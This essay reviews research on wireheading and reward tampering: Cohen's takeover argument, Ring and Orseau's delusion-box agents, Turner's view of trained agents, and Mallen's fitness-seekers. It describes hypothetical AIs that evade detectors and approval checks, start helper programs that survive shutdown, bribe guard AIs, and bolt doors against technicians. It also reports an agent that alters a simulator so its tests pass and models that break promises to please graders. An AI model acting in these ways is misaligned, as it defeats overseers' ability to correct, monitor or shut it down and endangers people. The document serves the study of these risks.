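Some proposed safeguards would give the agent even more to learn. If the operators never give a reward above 0.9 and can read the agent's forecasts, a forecast of 1 at every step would show that it expected to seize control of its reward. Cohen calls this about as good a detector as anyone could hope for. The detector works if the operators use it once, to catch the agent and destroy the machine. If they instead train the agent to avoid setting it off, the agent learns to take as much reward as it can without triggering it, which requires an accurate model of the detector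 and of the people who read it. A rule that a human must approve every action has a similar effect, because the agent then looks for actions that lead to power without looking suspicious, though Cohen thinks it would have needed such actions anyway.

Designers can build an agent whose forecasts all assume that nobody will press its off switch, so that it has no reason to guard the switch. Cohen argues that the agent can still foresee someone unplugging or bombing it, and that a good plan would survive this. It might start a second program to gain power and protect the reward. If people then switched off the original agent, a powerful system would remain, protecting the reward channel of a computer that might no longer be running.

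The helper also makes it less clear which system needs the accurate model. The original agent must know enough to design a good helper. After that, the helper could do the watching and planning, and the original could in principle sit in front of its paper and learn nothing more. Someone looking only at the original would see a passive machine, as expected on the harmless view.

Cohen doubts that using other AIs to guard the agent would help, because under the first four assumptions any guard smart enough to be useful would tamper with its own reward if it could. The advanced agent could offer to take over and give every guard the maximum reward forever, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. Two equally capable agents could share a comet defense with little loss to either, and leave people out of the arrangement. One of the podcast's hosts suggests giving one agent the goal of thwarting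 the other. Cohen compares this to having two people shoot basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides and hoping that the balls collide above it every time.

Cohen is probably right that a permanent standoff would be fragile. The offer to the guards is less convincing. A guard would have to trust a much smarter agent to keep honouring the deal after it no longer needed the guard's silence, and a guard with an accurate model of that agent might well conclude that the agent wouldn't. The guard's conclusion would depend on what the smarter agent had to gain from cheating and whether it could bind itself to the deal.

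Once the agent controls the camera, neither the number on the box nor the welfare of the people the box was measuring is of direct use to it. It still has reason to know whether those people are angry, what they can see and how they might reach the computer. It would also have reason to know about comets and how long its hardware is likely to last. It therefore still needs a lot of accurate information, but only about threats to its reward and how to counter them.

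### Whether six assumptions are enough

A critic who read Cohen's defense of the argument could follow it up to the claim that advanced agents may tamper with their rewards, but could not see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. Cohen's direct reply addressed other points, mainly what Assumption 1 was meant to include. The answer to this objection has to come from the argument about energy. The agent can always use more energy, a takeover is probably possible under Assumption 5, and people would lose the contest under Assumption 6.

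The critic still has a point, because the argument uses several premises that aren't on the list. The agent has to plan far ahead and learn about its environment as it acts, and Cohen acknowledges that the argument covers only such agents. The agent also has to keep receiving rewards, and its goal can't penalize using energy or having large effects on the world. Most importantly, the benefit of extra security must always outweigh the downsides of getting it, including the risk of provoking people who would otherwise have left the agent alone. Most of the second half of the argument depends on this premise, which none of the six assumptions provides.

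Assumption 5 is also weak as a general rule. Nobody has proved that a chatbot can't take over the world by choosing its words well, but that doesn't make it probable. Cohen agrees that taking over the world is very hard, and has designed a setup meant to violate this assumption, in which the agent cares only about rewards it receives while sealed in a room with its operator. Assumption 6 is more plausible, since it applies only where winning is possible. But people start with nearly all the power, and one of the podcast's hosts points out that large, capable groups of humans have tried to conquer the world and failed.

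If the argument is right, it would also be hard to test in advance. Cohen doubts that a weaker agent would show a milder version of the same behavior, because an agent that can't take over the world would expect people to shut it down for anything that looked bad, and so would do better to behave. Good behavior from a capable agent that plans far ahead is therefore roughly what Cohen would predict, but people would also see it if the argument were wrong.

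Using figures chosen to favor optimists, Cohen estimated at least a 39% chance that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Cohen allowed up to 48% for laws or other human action stopping anyone from deploying dangerous agents, 3% for there being almost nobody careless enough to run them, and 10% for every such agent happening to break at least one of the assumptions. Adding these as if they never overlapped gives at most a 61% chance of survival. The figures are one researcher's judgments, and they take for granted that an agent meeting all six assumptions would kill everyone. Anyone who doubts that would put the risk from this route lower.

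Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion by a different route and state its conditions mathematically. In their model, a designer has a true reward function *r*\*, which scores outcomes, but gives the agent only an approximation, *r̂*. The agent learns about its environment and then chooses the policy that maximizes *r̂*. A policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes is useless but safe, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor. A highly capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward function is far worse, because it may rearrange the world to suit a goal unrelated to anyone's wishes. They call a result catastrophic if its expected true value falls below a threshold set between the expected true values of these two cases.

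Marklund and colleagues then prove a lower limit on how much information *r̂* must carry about *r*\* to keep the result above the threshold. Under their conditions, the limit is too high for designers to meet realistically. Designers can fix any failure once they find it, but there are too many possible failures to rule out beforehand. Marklund and colleagues also note that most of the reward hacking in earlier research was benign, and they prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount would both avoid catastrophe and produce something valuable.

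This supports Cohen's view that the danger comes from competence. It doesn't show that a wireheaded agent would want to stay competent, because the agent in the proof learns about its environment before it chooses a policy and never has to decide whether to keep learning. The proof also covers a different failure, in which the measure is wrong from the start. The magic box measures the right thing, but the agent intervenes between the box and itself.

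One of their examples does involve tampering, and it would be dangerous even if the agent did nothing to defend its reward. A coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and the system shuts down part of the grid to protect it. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This raises both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The view that a tampering AI would be harmless doesn't account for the damage it can do by corrupting inputs that people also rely on.

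The first half of Cohen and colleagues' case holds up well for the agents it describes. An agent that picks its actions by the reward it predicts, plans far ahead and understands how its reward reaches it has a strong reason to tamper, and an accurate model helps it do so sooner. The second half shows that such an agent would have something to lose and would benefit from seeing threats coming, but not that it would go on to take everything. It also assumes that the agent can still watch for those threats, which a robot with a single camera can't do while a photograph covers the lens.

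## The case that it depends on which inputs are replaced

Whether a tampering agent can still watch for threats depends on which of its inputs it falsifies. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent that could all falsify their inputs. They concluded that one kind would keep watching the world and defend itself, two would have to blind themselves to achieve their goals, and one would mostly leave its inputs alone.

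The four agents are idealized variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfectly rational agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives each one a starting probability. It discards the programs that its experience contradicts, then takes the action with the highest expected value according to the remaining programs. No real computer could run AIXI, but it never fails through poor reasoning, so whatever goes wrong must come from what it is trying to maximize.

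Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) points out that the arguments about tampering look formal but aren't complete proofs.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into two parts. The inner environment is the ordinary world, which for the cleaning robot means the office, the dirt and the technician. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent. It runs a program on each observation from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent.

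The agent writes the program. One part of each action, such as mopping, affects the inner environment, and another part sets the box's program for that step. If the inner environment sends the observation o<sub>e</sub> and the agent has chosen the program d, the agent receives d(o<sub>e</sub>). At the start, d passes every observation through unchanged.

A program that always returns a picture of a spotless floor has the same effect as the photograph on the lens. One that sets the reward to its maximum and leaves the picture unchanged has the same effect as overwriting the reward number. The agent can also mix the two, for example by letting the true picture through on every tenth step.

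The agent doesn't know at first that part of each action goes to a box and has to learn this from experience. Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment can't read the box's program, which leaves out the suspicious operator in Cohen's argument.

### Four things to maximize

The four agents reason in the same way and differ in what they score and how they weigh the future:

- The *reward agent* receives observations that consist of a reward between 0 and 1 and some other information. It maximizes its total reward over a fixed number of future steps.
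- The *goal-seeker* scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once. Each step of delay halves the value of success.
- The *prediction-seeker* scores 1 every time it correctly predicts its next observation, and counts the same number of future steps as the reward agent.
- The *knowledge-seeker* tries to make its history of observations as improbable as possible, judged by its starting beliefs, at a fixed point in the future. Most of the worlds it once thought possible could not have produced an improbable history, so in effect it tries to rule out as many worlds as it can.

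A goal-seeking cleaning robot might aim to see three clean rooms in a row. A prediction-seeking one would try to predict its camera's next picture, and a knowledge-seeking one would look for pictures it could learn from.

### How sure the reward agent has to be

The reward agent can set the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Whether it should do so depends on P, the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r, the average reward it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it.

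If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets a reward of 1 per step. If the box doesn't exist, the agent might get nothing. Its expected reward per step is therefore at least P.

If the AI doesn't try, it gets r in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one, so its expected reward is at most Pr + (1 − P).

The agent will certainly use the box once the lowest possible value of trying exceeds the highest possible value of not trying:

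P > Pr + 1 − P, which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that gets no reward without the box needs P above 0.5. At an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 0.67, and at 0.9 it is 0.91.

An agent that already gets a high reward, r, at each step needs to be more certain that the box exists, because it has less to gain from using it. If the box exists, using it adds 1 − r per step, and if it doesn't, the agent could lose as much as 1. When r is 0, the possible gain and loss are equal, so the agent needs better than even odds. When r is 0.9, it could gain 0.1 or lose 1, so it needs odds better than ten to one, a probability of about 0.91. An agent that already gets 1 at every step has nothing to gain from the box.

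These thresholds are the highest values of P the agent could need before it starts tampering, because the calculation uses the assumptions least favorable to tampering. Suppose instead that the agent expects its usual r whether or not there is a box, and expects nothing from a failed attempt. Tampering is then worthwhile once P exceeds r, so an agent earning 0.5 would need P to be above 0.5 instead of 0.67. If the agent loses nothing by a failed attempt, any chance that the box exists is enough to make tampering worthwhile.

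For any r below 1 the threshold is also below 1, and Hibbard notes in restating the argument that an exploring agent can bring P as close to 1 as it likes. But the agent does have to explore, and Ring and Orseau assume that theirs has already explored enough. In one experiment in *AIXIjs*, an agent started with a strong belief that the squares around it were traps. It expected a penalty of 5 per step forever if it fell into a trap, but only 1 for waiting, so it stayed in its corner for the whole run and never found out that there were no traps. An agent with similar beliefs about experiments on its own inputs would never discover the box.

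### False success and easy predictions

The goal-seeker may need far less certainty than the reward agent. Suppose the cleaning robot would need ten steps to clean three rooms and see them clean, but the box could show it three false pictures in three steps. Each step halves the value of success, so the real route is worth 1/2<sup>10</sup>, or 1/1,024. The false pictures are worth 1/2<sup>3</sup>, or 1/8, if the box exists. The robot will use the box by the time P, the probability that the box exists, exceeds 1/128, or just under 1%. If the real route were as short as the false one, the box would offer no advantage.

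The prediction-seeker learns by making mistakes, and the box lets it stop making them. Each mistake rules out at least half of the worlds it still considered possible, weighted by probability. Suppose that the worlds containing a box start with a combined probability of 1/8, and that the actual world, with every detail of the office, starts with a probability of 1/2<sup>1000</sup>. The agent might need about three mistakes to learn that there is a box, but about a thousand to learn how the whole office works. After the first few, it can set the box to send a blank picture at every step and never make another mistake, so it will know very little about the office.

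Whether to call this wireheading is partly a matter of taste. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) regards the reward agent as a precise match for the rat with the electrode. The other agents have no reward signal, so they fit the comparison less exactly, though Hibbard finds it natural to extend it to them.

### Adding mortality

None of the agents so far has anything to lose by tampering, and neither does the agent in the *AIXIjs* grid with the sensor-modifying tile. It looks six steps ahead and at first searches for a tile that dispenses reward. Once the sensor tile comes within range, it gives up the search and heads straight there. After that it has no incentive to do anything useful, because every action brings the maximum reward. It becomes passive, as the harmless view predicts, but in a world where nothing can take the reward away.

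Ring and Orseau then make their agents mortal by storing each agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. In the office, the robot's software would sit on a drive that the technician can replace. They also introduce a *survival agent*, whose only goal is to keep its original program. It scores 1 at every step where its program is still the original one and 0 at every other step.

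Their central result is that, in a special case, the best possible reward agent behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent. Three conditions define the case:

- The stored program can only be the original agent or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of 0.
- The agent receives full information about the inner environment, including its true reward, beside the false reward from the box.
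- The agent already knows how its environment works.

While the original program is running, it sets the box to report 1, so its reward is 1. If the environment replaces the program with the simpleton, the reward falls to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, which is also when the survival agent scores 1. Both agents look the same number of steps ahead, so they rank every plan for dealing with the world the same way.

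Suppose the robot looks 100 steps ahead and knows that the technician will install the simpleton after step 20. If it does nothing, it collects a total reward of 20. If it can keep the technician out by bolting the door, it collects 100. The robot loses no reward by bolting the door, since the box reports 1 whatever the robot is doing. So, contrary to the harmless view, the robot strongly prefers bolting the door even while it receives the maximum reward, and it needs accurate knowledge of the technician and the door to succeed.

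The condition about the simpleton ensures that an agent that loses its program also loses its reward. If the technician instead planned to install a program that only kept the box reporting 1, the reward agent would lose no reward and could let the technician in, while the survival agent would still bolt the door. A reward agent therefore defends its program only as long as its reward depends on that program. This fits Cohen's suggestion that an agent might leave the defense of its reward to a helper and let people switch off the original agent.

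The result assumes that the agent already knows its environment, so it proves that the agent would use an accurate model but not that it would try to acquire one. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect that a learning agent would end up behaving the same way. They also say that a survival agent benefits from exploring when it can do so safely, although they argue that it would stop exploring in some environments.

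They believe the special case has a wider meaning, and that reward agents in the real world could behave just like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". That is plausible where shutting the agent down would end its reward, which is what people usually mean by switching an AI off. But the claim is still an extrapolation from a world with two possible programs.

### Safety or satisfaction

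The reward agent can defend itself so well because it falsifies only its reward and leaves its other inputs intact. It can still see and hear someone approaching while the box sets its reward to 1. Ring and Orseau think the goal- and prediction-seekers resemble human drug users more closely, because those agents have to replace what they see.

The goal-seeker's score depends on its observations, so false observations generally have to replace true ones. While the cleaning robot looks at three false pictures of clean rooms, it misses three true pictures, one of which might have shown the technician reaching for the drive.

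Ring and Orseau expect one of two results. The agent may first find a safe state in the real world, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with its environment, and then use the box for as long as it needs. Or it may pursue its goal in the real world and use the box only if the real route is dangerous enough to make the box look better.

All of these ways of becoming safe require accurate knowledge before the agent blinds itself. An agent can't hide without knowing who is looking for it, and it can't negotiate without some idea of what the other side wants. Cohen and colleagues fear that an agent guarding its camera would eliminate threats. An agent that expected to be blind afterwards might have to eliminate them more thoroughly, because it couldn't respond to any it had missed. A self-blinding agent could therefore still do harm before it blinds itself.

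How much preparation is worthwhile depends on the agent's patience, and Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker has very little. Suppose the robot could spend two steps locking the door before it used the box. The delay would cut the value of success to a quarter, so to be worthwhile, locking the door would have to make success more than four times as likely. If the robot's chance of finishing undisturbed rose from 20% to 90%, it would lock the door. If its chance was already 50%, it would go straight to the box. Once it had seen its three clean rooms, it couldn't score again and would have no reason to care about the technician.

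The prediction-seeker's problem lasts longer because it can keep scoring. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which a simpleton replaces the agent and lets all the true observations through. The real world is hard to predict, so the score would fall sharply. To avoid this, the agent has to survive, and for that it may need information about its surroundings. But it might fail to predict each true observation it lets in, and looking for information can also be dangerous. Ring and Orseau call this the agent's "cruel dilemma" and suspect that the agent would find the box very attractive anyway.

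For example, suppose the agent looks 1,000 steps ahead and scores almost nothing once the simpleton takes over. If it stays blind, it expects to last 500 steps and score 500. If it looks at the real world on every tenth step, it gets all 100 of those predictions wrong but lasts the full 1,000 steps and scores 900, so it does better to look. In a safer office, where it would last 950 steps without looking, it does better to stay blind. Accurate information therefore helps this agent only when the danger is great enough that the steps it gains by looking outnumber the predictions it gets wrong.

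A reward agent can face the same choice if it tampers with inputs that also show it the world, as with the robot that has a photograph over its lens. Everitt and colleagues describe a capable AI that builds a delusion box around both itself and the program that computes its reward. Unless that AI kept some separate view of the world, it would be as blind as the goal-seeker. The delusion function in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, changes only the reward, so the agent keeps its other information. The survival result applies directly only to a system that receives its reward separately from its view of the world.

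In some agents, the reward may not be clearly separate from the observation. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) point out in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* that agents embedded in their environment lack clear input and output channels, and can reason about and modify their own internal parts. Changing the reward in such an agent could disturb other things the agent relies on.

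### Agents that leave the box alone

The knowledge-seeker has little use for the box because it wrote the box's program and already knows what the program will show. Every world that contains a box would produce the same false observations, so with the probabilities from the earlier example, those observations can't bring the probability of its history below 1/8, the combined probability of those worlds. True observations can rule out most of those worlds too, and bring the probability down towards 1/2<sup>1000</sup>. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a knowledge-seeker that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the knowledge-seeker won't use the box consistently.

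Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the argument may fail if the box can produce random observations. Suppose the agent could tell the box to toss a fair coin at every step. Each toss would halve the probability of the agent's history. After a thousand tosses, the agent would have learned nothing, but that probability would be as low as if it had learned everything about the office.

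Noise from the outside world causes the same problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that an agent that seeks unpredictable observations gets distracted by noise instead of working out which world it is in. *AIXIjs* demonstrated this by putting a tile that gave off random signals next to the agent's starting position. Two agents of this type stopped exploring and watched the tile indefinitely.

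*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a repaired version that doesn't treat noise as information. It values an observation by how much it expects the observation to change its beliefs, so once it knows that a coin is fair, it gains nothing from another toss. In *AIXIjs* it ignored the noisy tile. On another small grid, it visited an average of almost 99% of the reachable tiles within 200 steps over 50 runs, compared with about 87% and 73% for the two older types.

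Even this agent can run out of things to learn. When *AIXIjs* gave it a simpler model, in which the only unknown was the location of the reward dispenser, it wandered at random after finding the dispenser. No action could teach it anything more, so all actions were equally good, as they are for an immortal reward agent whose reward is already at its maximum.

A mortal knowledge-seeker also has to protect its program, because the simpleton wouldn't choose its experiments intelligently. But survival isn't enough, since an agent can stay alive for a long time without learning anything. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeker may be the most suitable design for a general AI. Hibbard objects that its goal is very specialized and that it could still take harmful actions to achieve it. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes it as needing no teacher to reward it, which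 also means that it has no particular reason to do a task such as cleaning an office.

Hibbard's own solution is an agent like the cleaning robot that scored the floor instead of the picture. One of his examples has three on/off variables that usually repeat a seven-step pattern, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the hidden one. It can overwrite what it sees, but that wouldn't improve its guesses and would make it lose track of the pattern. After 69 steps without looking, at least one slip would be more likely than not. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone.

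*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* compares the choice between these designs to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives a person the most pleasant delusions possible but makes them useless to the real world. A reward agent would enter the machine, but an agent that scores the state of the world would not. Hibbard shows this only through examples, and his method is open to Cohen's doubt that designers can locate a goal inside a model the agent learns.

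Hibbard also notes an exception. If the world is fully predictable and the agent has learned an accurate model of it, further observations have no value to it, so it has no reason to keep observing. The goal- and prediction-seekers would also find such a world easier, because an agent that knew exactly when the technician was coming could use the box between visits without risk. Ring and Orseau treat every possible world as a predictable program, so in their model blindness endangers only an agent that is still learning which world it is in. In a real office, where people come and go unpredictably, a blind agent would become less and less sure who was in the room, even with a perfect model.

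## The case that trained agents would not pursue reward in the first place

Ring and Orseau's agents maximize whatever score their designers write down. Developers of real AI systems mostly train a neural network instead, by rewarding some of its behavior, and the network ends up with whatever goals or habits that training produces. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward probably won't be the main thing such a network wants. If he is right, much of the dispute about wireheading concerns an agent that training is unlikely to produce.

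### What reward does to a network

Turner had in mind policy-gradient reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a network assigns a probability to each possible action based on what it observes. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely in similar situations.

Suppose the cleaning robot sees a dirty floor and is equally likely to mop or to wander off. It mops and gets a reward of 10. Under one standard update rule, with a step size of 0.1, its probability of mopping the next time rises from 50% to about 73%. A reward of 4 would have raised it to about 60%. The reward determines how much the network changes, but the network never has to receive the reward as an input.

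Turner therefore suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". In the essay's main example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot is handling trash when the button is pressed, so the presses strengthen its habits of recognizing trash and picking it up. The robot later realizes it could press the button itself. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but its training has given it no reason to want that.

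Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for spreading genes, yet people don't generally make that their goal. Training also selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If agents get reward only when they reach a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then an agent that wants reward, one that wants the goal and one that wants red things all earn the same score.

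Cohen's box and camera hypotheses were equally hard to tell apart, but Cohen's agent runs an experiment to find out which is correct. Turner's agent has no such question to answer, because training has left it with one of these goals, which it pursues.

Theorems prove that certain learning algorithms eventually find the behavior with the highest reward. Turner points out that the theorems require far more exploration than is possible in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill people and wirehead, but doubts that trained systems will come to resemble AIXI.

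Turner also argues that an intelligent agent that already wants trash put away would deliberately avoid the button, for much the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot refused to change its register. Turner adds an explanation of how an agent might come to have such a goal, but it depends on when the agent first encounters the button. A robot that bumped into the button early in training would learn to press it, so Turner advises keeping it out of reach until the robot can foresee the effect of pressing it.

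In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" methods, in which the agent doesn't plan by using a world model to forecast reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Gwern is clearly right about agents that choose their plans by forecast reward, including the robot that taped a photograph over its lens. Turner claimed only that any desire trained agents had for reward would probably be weaker than their other goals, not that they would have none.

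### The monk and the video games

One critic of Cohen's argument illustrated Turner's point with a monk who declines narcotics. The monk can work out that the drugs would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but declines because taking them would also redirect the monk's goals toward the drugs. Cohen's first assumption, that an advanced agent will think of the hypotheses a human would, could therefore be true of an agent that never tampers. The monk's refusal also depends on accurately predicting what the drugs would do.

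Turner's side suggested that the agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another could play as people do, starting with some idea of what counts as success and adjusting it to each game. Cohen replied that the agent would then be treating reward as evidence of success, finding out what causes reward, and doing that. This is the same behavior as deliberately pursuing reward, even if the agent's deeper motive is a love of games. Cohen compares this to predicting that Edward Snowden, who leaked secret US intelligence files, would probably be arrested if he tried to enter the White House, whatever his reason for going.

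This reply works as long as an agent with the deeper motive would act the same way as one pursuing reward. Someone who plays chess for love and someone who plays for prize money will both study openings. But if a thief offers them both the money without a game, only the second has a reason to accept. Tampering similarly gives an agent reward without the task, so its motive matters when it gets the chance to tamper.

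The strength of Cohen's argument then depends largely on whether new rewards can still change the agent's idea of success. An agent that has to learn a new game every day must let rewards change that idea. When it holds a sheet of paper in front of the camera and its reward rises, it may conclude that success always depended on what the camera sees. By contrast, the monk's idea of a good life is settled, so an unexpected pleasure wouldn't change it. Cohen's argument is therefore stronger for agents that learn what to do from reward while they work than for agents whose goals became fixed during earlier training.

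Cohen also thinks that people are weak evidence about trained AI, because many human desires, such as sexual attraction, are innate, so it isn't surprising that people want things other than reward. The critic replied that Turner and Pope's theory of human values already includes reward circuits built in by the genes. Even so, the example of the monk shows only that a mind can understand a reward and refuse it. It is little evidence of how often training would produce such a mind.

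### Guarding the button without wanting reward

Turner's essay includes a concession in a footnote from Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the argument. Pope thinks the trash robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

Suppose the trainer decides that the robot should leave glass bottles for a recycling collector, and starts pressing the button only when the robot leaves them. After enough presses, the robot would stop putting bottles in the can. If the robot wants all trash in the can and foresees this change, it has a reason to keep the trainer away from the button, even though a press gives it nothing it wants.

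An agent can therefore have reason to defend its reward channel without wanting reward. To do so, it needs to know who can reach the button, what they plan to reward, and how the presses would change it. Cohen's agent needs much of the same knowledge to guard its sheet of paper, but it would be defending its reward, while the trash robot would be defending its current values. Cutting the wire from the button would be a disaster for an agent that wants reward but good for the trash robot, because button presses could no longer change its values. Both agents would have reason to stop a technician who came to replace their software.

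The trash robot still has to know where the trash is. A reward-seeker can lose interest in its original task once it controls the signal, but an agent that takes control of the button to protect a goal in the world needs to know as much about the world as it did before, and also needs to know about its trainers.

Pope's concession applies to a trained agent only if, like the robot, it understands its own training and cares about what it will meet after the next update, which for the robot is trash. Turner says that training produces some simple habits, such as grabbing trash when it appears in the middle of the camera's view. A robot with only such habits wouldn't guard anything. Pope's concession applies more to trained agents that plan further ahead.

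### Wanting the button pressed

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes set out an intermediate view in 2025 about agents that plan with a learned world model, learn to estimate how good each possible future would be, and keep learning while they work. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this.

If designers connect such an agent's reward to a large red button on the wall, where the agent can see it, each press comes just before the reward, so the agent learns to value the press. It then wants someone to press the button and probably doesn't want reward as such, just as a hungry person wants to eat and needn't think about the reward signals in the brain. Byrnes expects the agent to learn this after a few presses, much as one delicious meal is enough to make a person plan a return to the restaurant, including which bus to take.

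Byrnes and Turner reach different conclusions largely because they imagine different training. Turner's robot has already learned to value putting trash away by the time it can reach the button. Byrnes's agent sees the button pressed before every reward, and its designers have turned off its other drives. Byrnes thinks designers could set up an agent either way.

Faking its own observations would not help this agent much. If it wrongly concluded that any red button would work, it would get someone to press another one, receive no reward, and learn that it was the wrong button. If it faked an observation of a press, it should likewise receive no reward and learn from the mistake, unless it had also taken control of the reward. The agent therefore needs to tell the real button from imitations, and to know who might press it and what would persuade them. If it can foresee that presses without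 reward would make it lose interest in the button, it also has a reason to guard the wire.

With enough power, such an agent might force or drug people into pressing the button, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons connected to itself. Byrnes thinks it would probably want to kill most or all people to stop them from interfering. The outcome is hard to predict because it depends on how the agent applies what it has learned to new situations. Byrnes calls the scheme a terrible plan and discusses it partly to show how it would fail.

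One reader objected that drug addicts often look for a better drug, or wish they could stop wanting the one they take. A more intelligent version of the agent might likewise come to want something else, such as the internal state that a press produces. Byrnes answered that addicts are conflicted because they have other drives, which this agent would lack, and that further experience would correct any mistaken idea of what was good. The second answer holds only while the agent accepts correction. An agent that valued the wrong thing and understood its own training would have the same reason to prevent correction that Pope describes.

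Hiding the button would remove the visible event that the agent learns to want. Byrnes expects it would then learn to value *seeming* to finish its task, and to avoid getting caught. It would need an accurate idea of what its overseers could see, even though it would have no button to guard.

### Fitness-seekers

Modern language models weaken one of Turner's arguments. Turner assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after it acquired other goals, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If it is already thinking about how to get a high reward while it works, training can strengthen that way of thinking. It may also have absorbed the idea that clever AIs pursue reward, and act accordingly.

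Turner acknowledges overlooking this in 2022 and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than before. But Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably chooses reward over the task when it can have only one. Turner thinks almost all the cheating people saw in models from 2025 came from exploiting badly specified tasks. For example, a model that writes the expected answers to a set of tests into its program may not be pursuing the reward signal itself.

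Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has proposed a way to compare the possible motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers how well each motive would do in training. As an illustration, suppose a coding AI trains on 100 tasks, and five of them have faulty tests that reject correct programs. An AI that wants only to write correct programs passes 95. Three others could pass all 100:

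- A *reward-seeker* does whatever it expects to earn reward.
- A *schemer* has some long-term goal of its own and plays along so that the developers will deploy it.
- A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower motives, such as writing good code in most cases and cheating when it recognizes a faulty test.

The kludge is closest to what Turner expects. All three get the same scores, so developers can't tell from the scores which one they have trained. Mallen thinks varied training favors the first two, because a kludge's bundle of narrow motives may contain nothing useful for an unfamiliar task. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, a kludge might be enough.

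*Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, Redwood Research, January 2026) argues that reward is only one of several similar things a trained AI might want. "Fitness" means success at being selected by the training process or the developers. A fitness-seeker might want a high reward for the whole current task, or only the later rewards that training will credit to its present action. Another type, the influence-seeker, wants to be the AI that the developers deploy and will give up reward for it.

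These types would treat control of their reward differently. Suppose developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own training on an isolated computer, to see what it does. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then replace it. An influence-seeker should behave well, because the developers would replace it if it wireheaded. It doesn't value high reward in itself, but it needs to know what the developers look for and whether they are watching.

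Mallen also notes that reward-seekers may have no reward to seek after training ends. Such an AI might act as if it were still in training, however unlikely that seemed. It would then need a detailed picture of a reward process that might no longer exist, so that it could work out what a grader would reward.

By May 2026, Mallen was arguing in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that the misbehavior of current systems increasingly resembled fitness-seeking, though it was still somewhat incoherent. Baum (2026) makes a related point in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, arguing that training can favor AIs that treat a safety rule as an obstacle if breaking the rule earns more on average than the penalties take away.

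The most direct evidence on whether trained agents pursue reward comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which used invented documents to give copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewarded. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, before any safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

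This is good evidence that training made the model care more about its grader's preferences, but not that it wanted reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues reward only to protect another goal. The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned many ways to cheat but developed only a slight drive to use them. Turner's prediction has held so far, but the claim that training gives a system no particular reason to think about reward has not held up well for language models.

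### Designs that remove the motive

Some researchers would rather design an agent that has no reason to tamper than rely on training to produce one. Hibbard's model-based utility functions generalize the example of the cleaning robot that scored the floor instead of the picture. The agent first finds the model that best explains its history of actions and observations, preferring simpler models. It then uses the designers' utility function to score the world as that model describes it.

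This gives the robot a reason to keep its view clear. Suppose there are six patches of dirt in one of two rooms, the robot doesn't know which, and it has time to mop six patches. With the lens covered, it has to choose a room at random and removes three patches on average. If it first peels off the photograph and looks, which takes as long as mopping one patch, it removes five.

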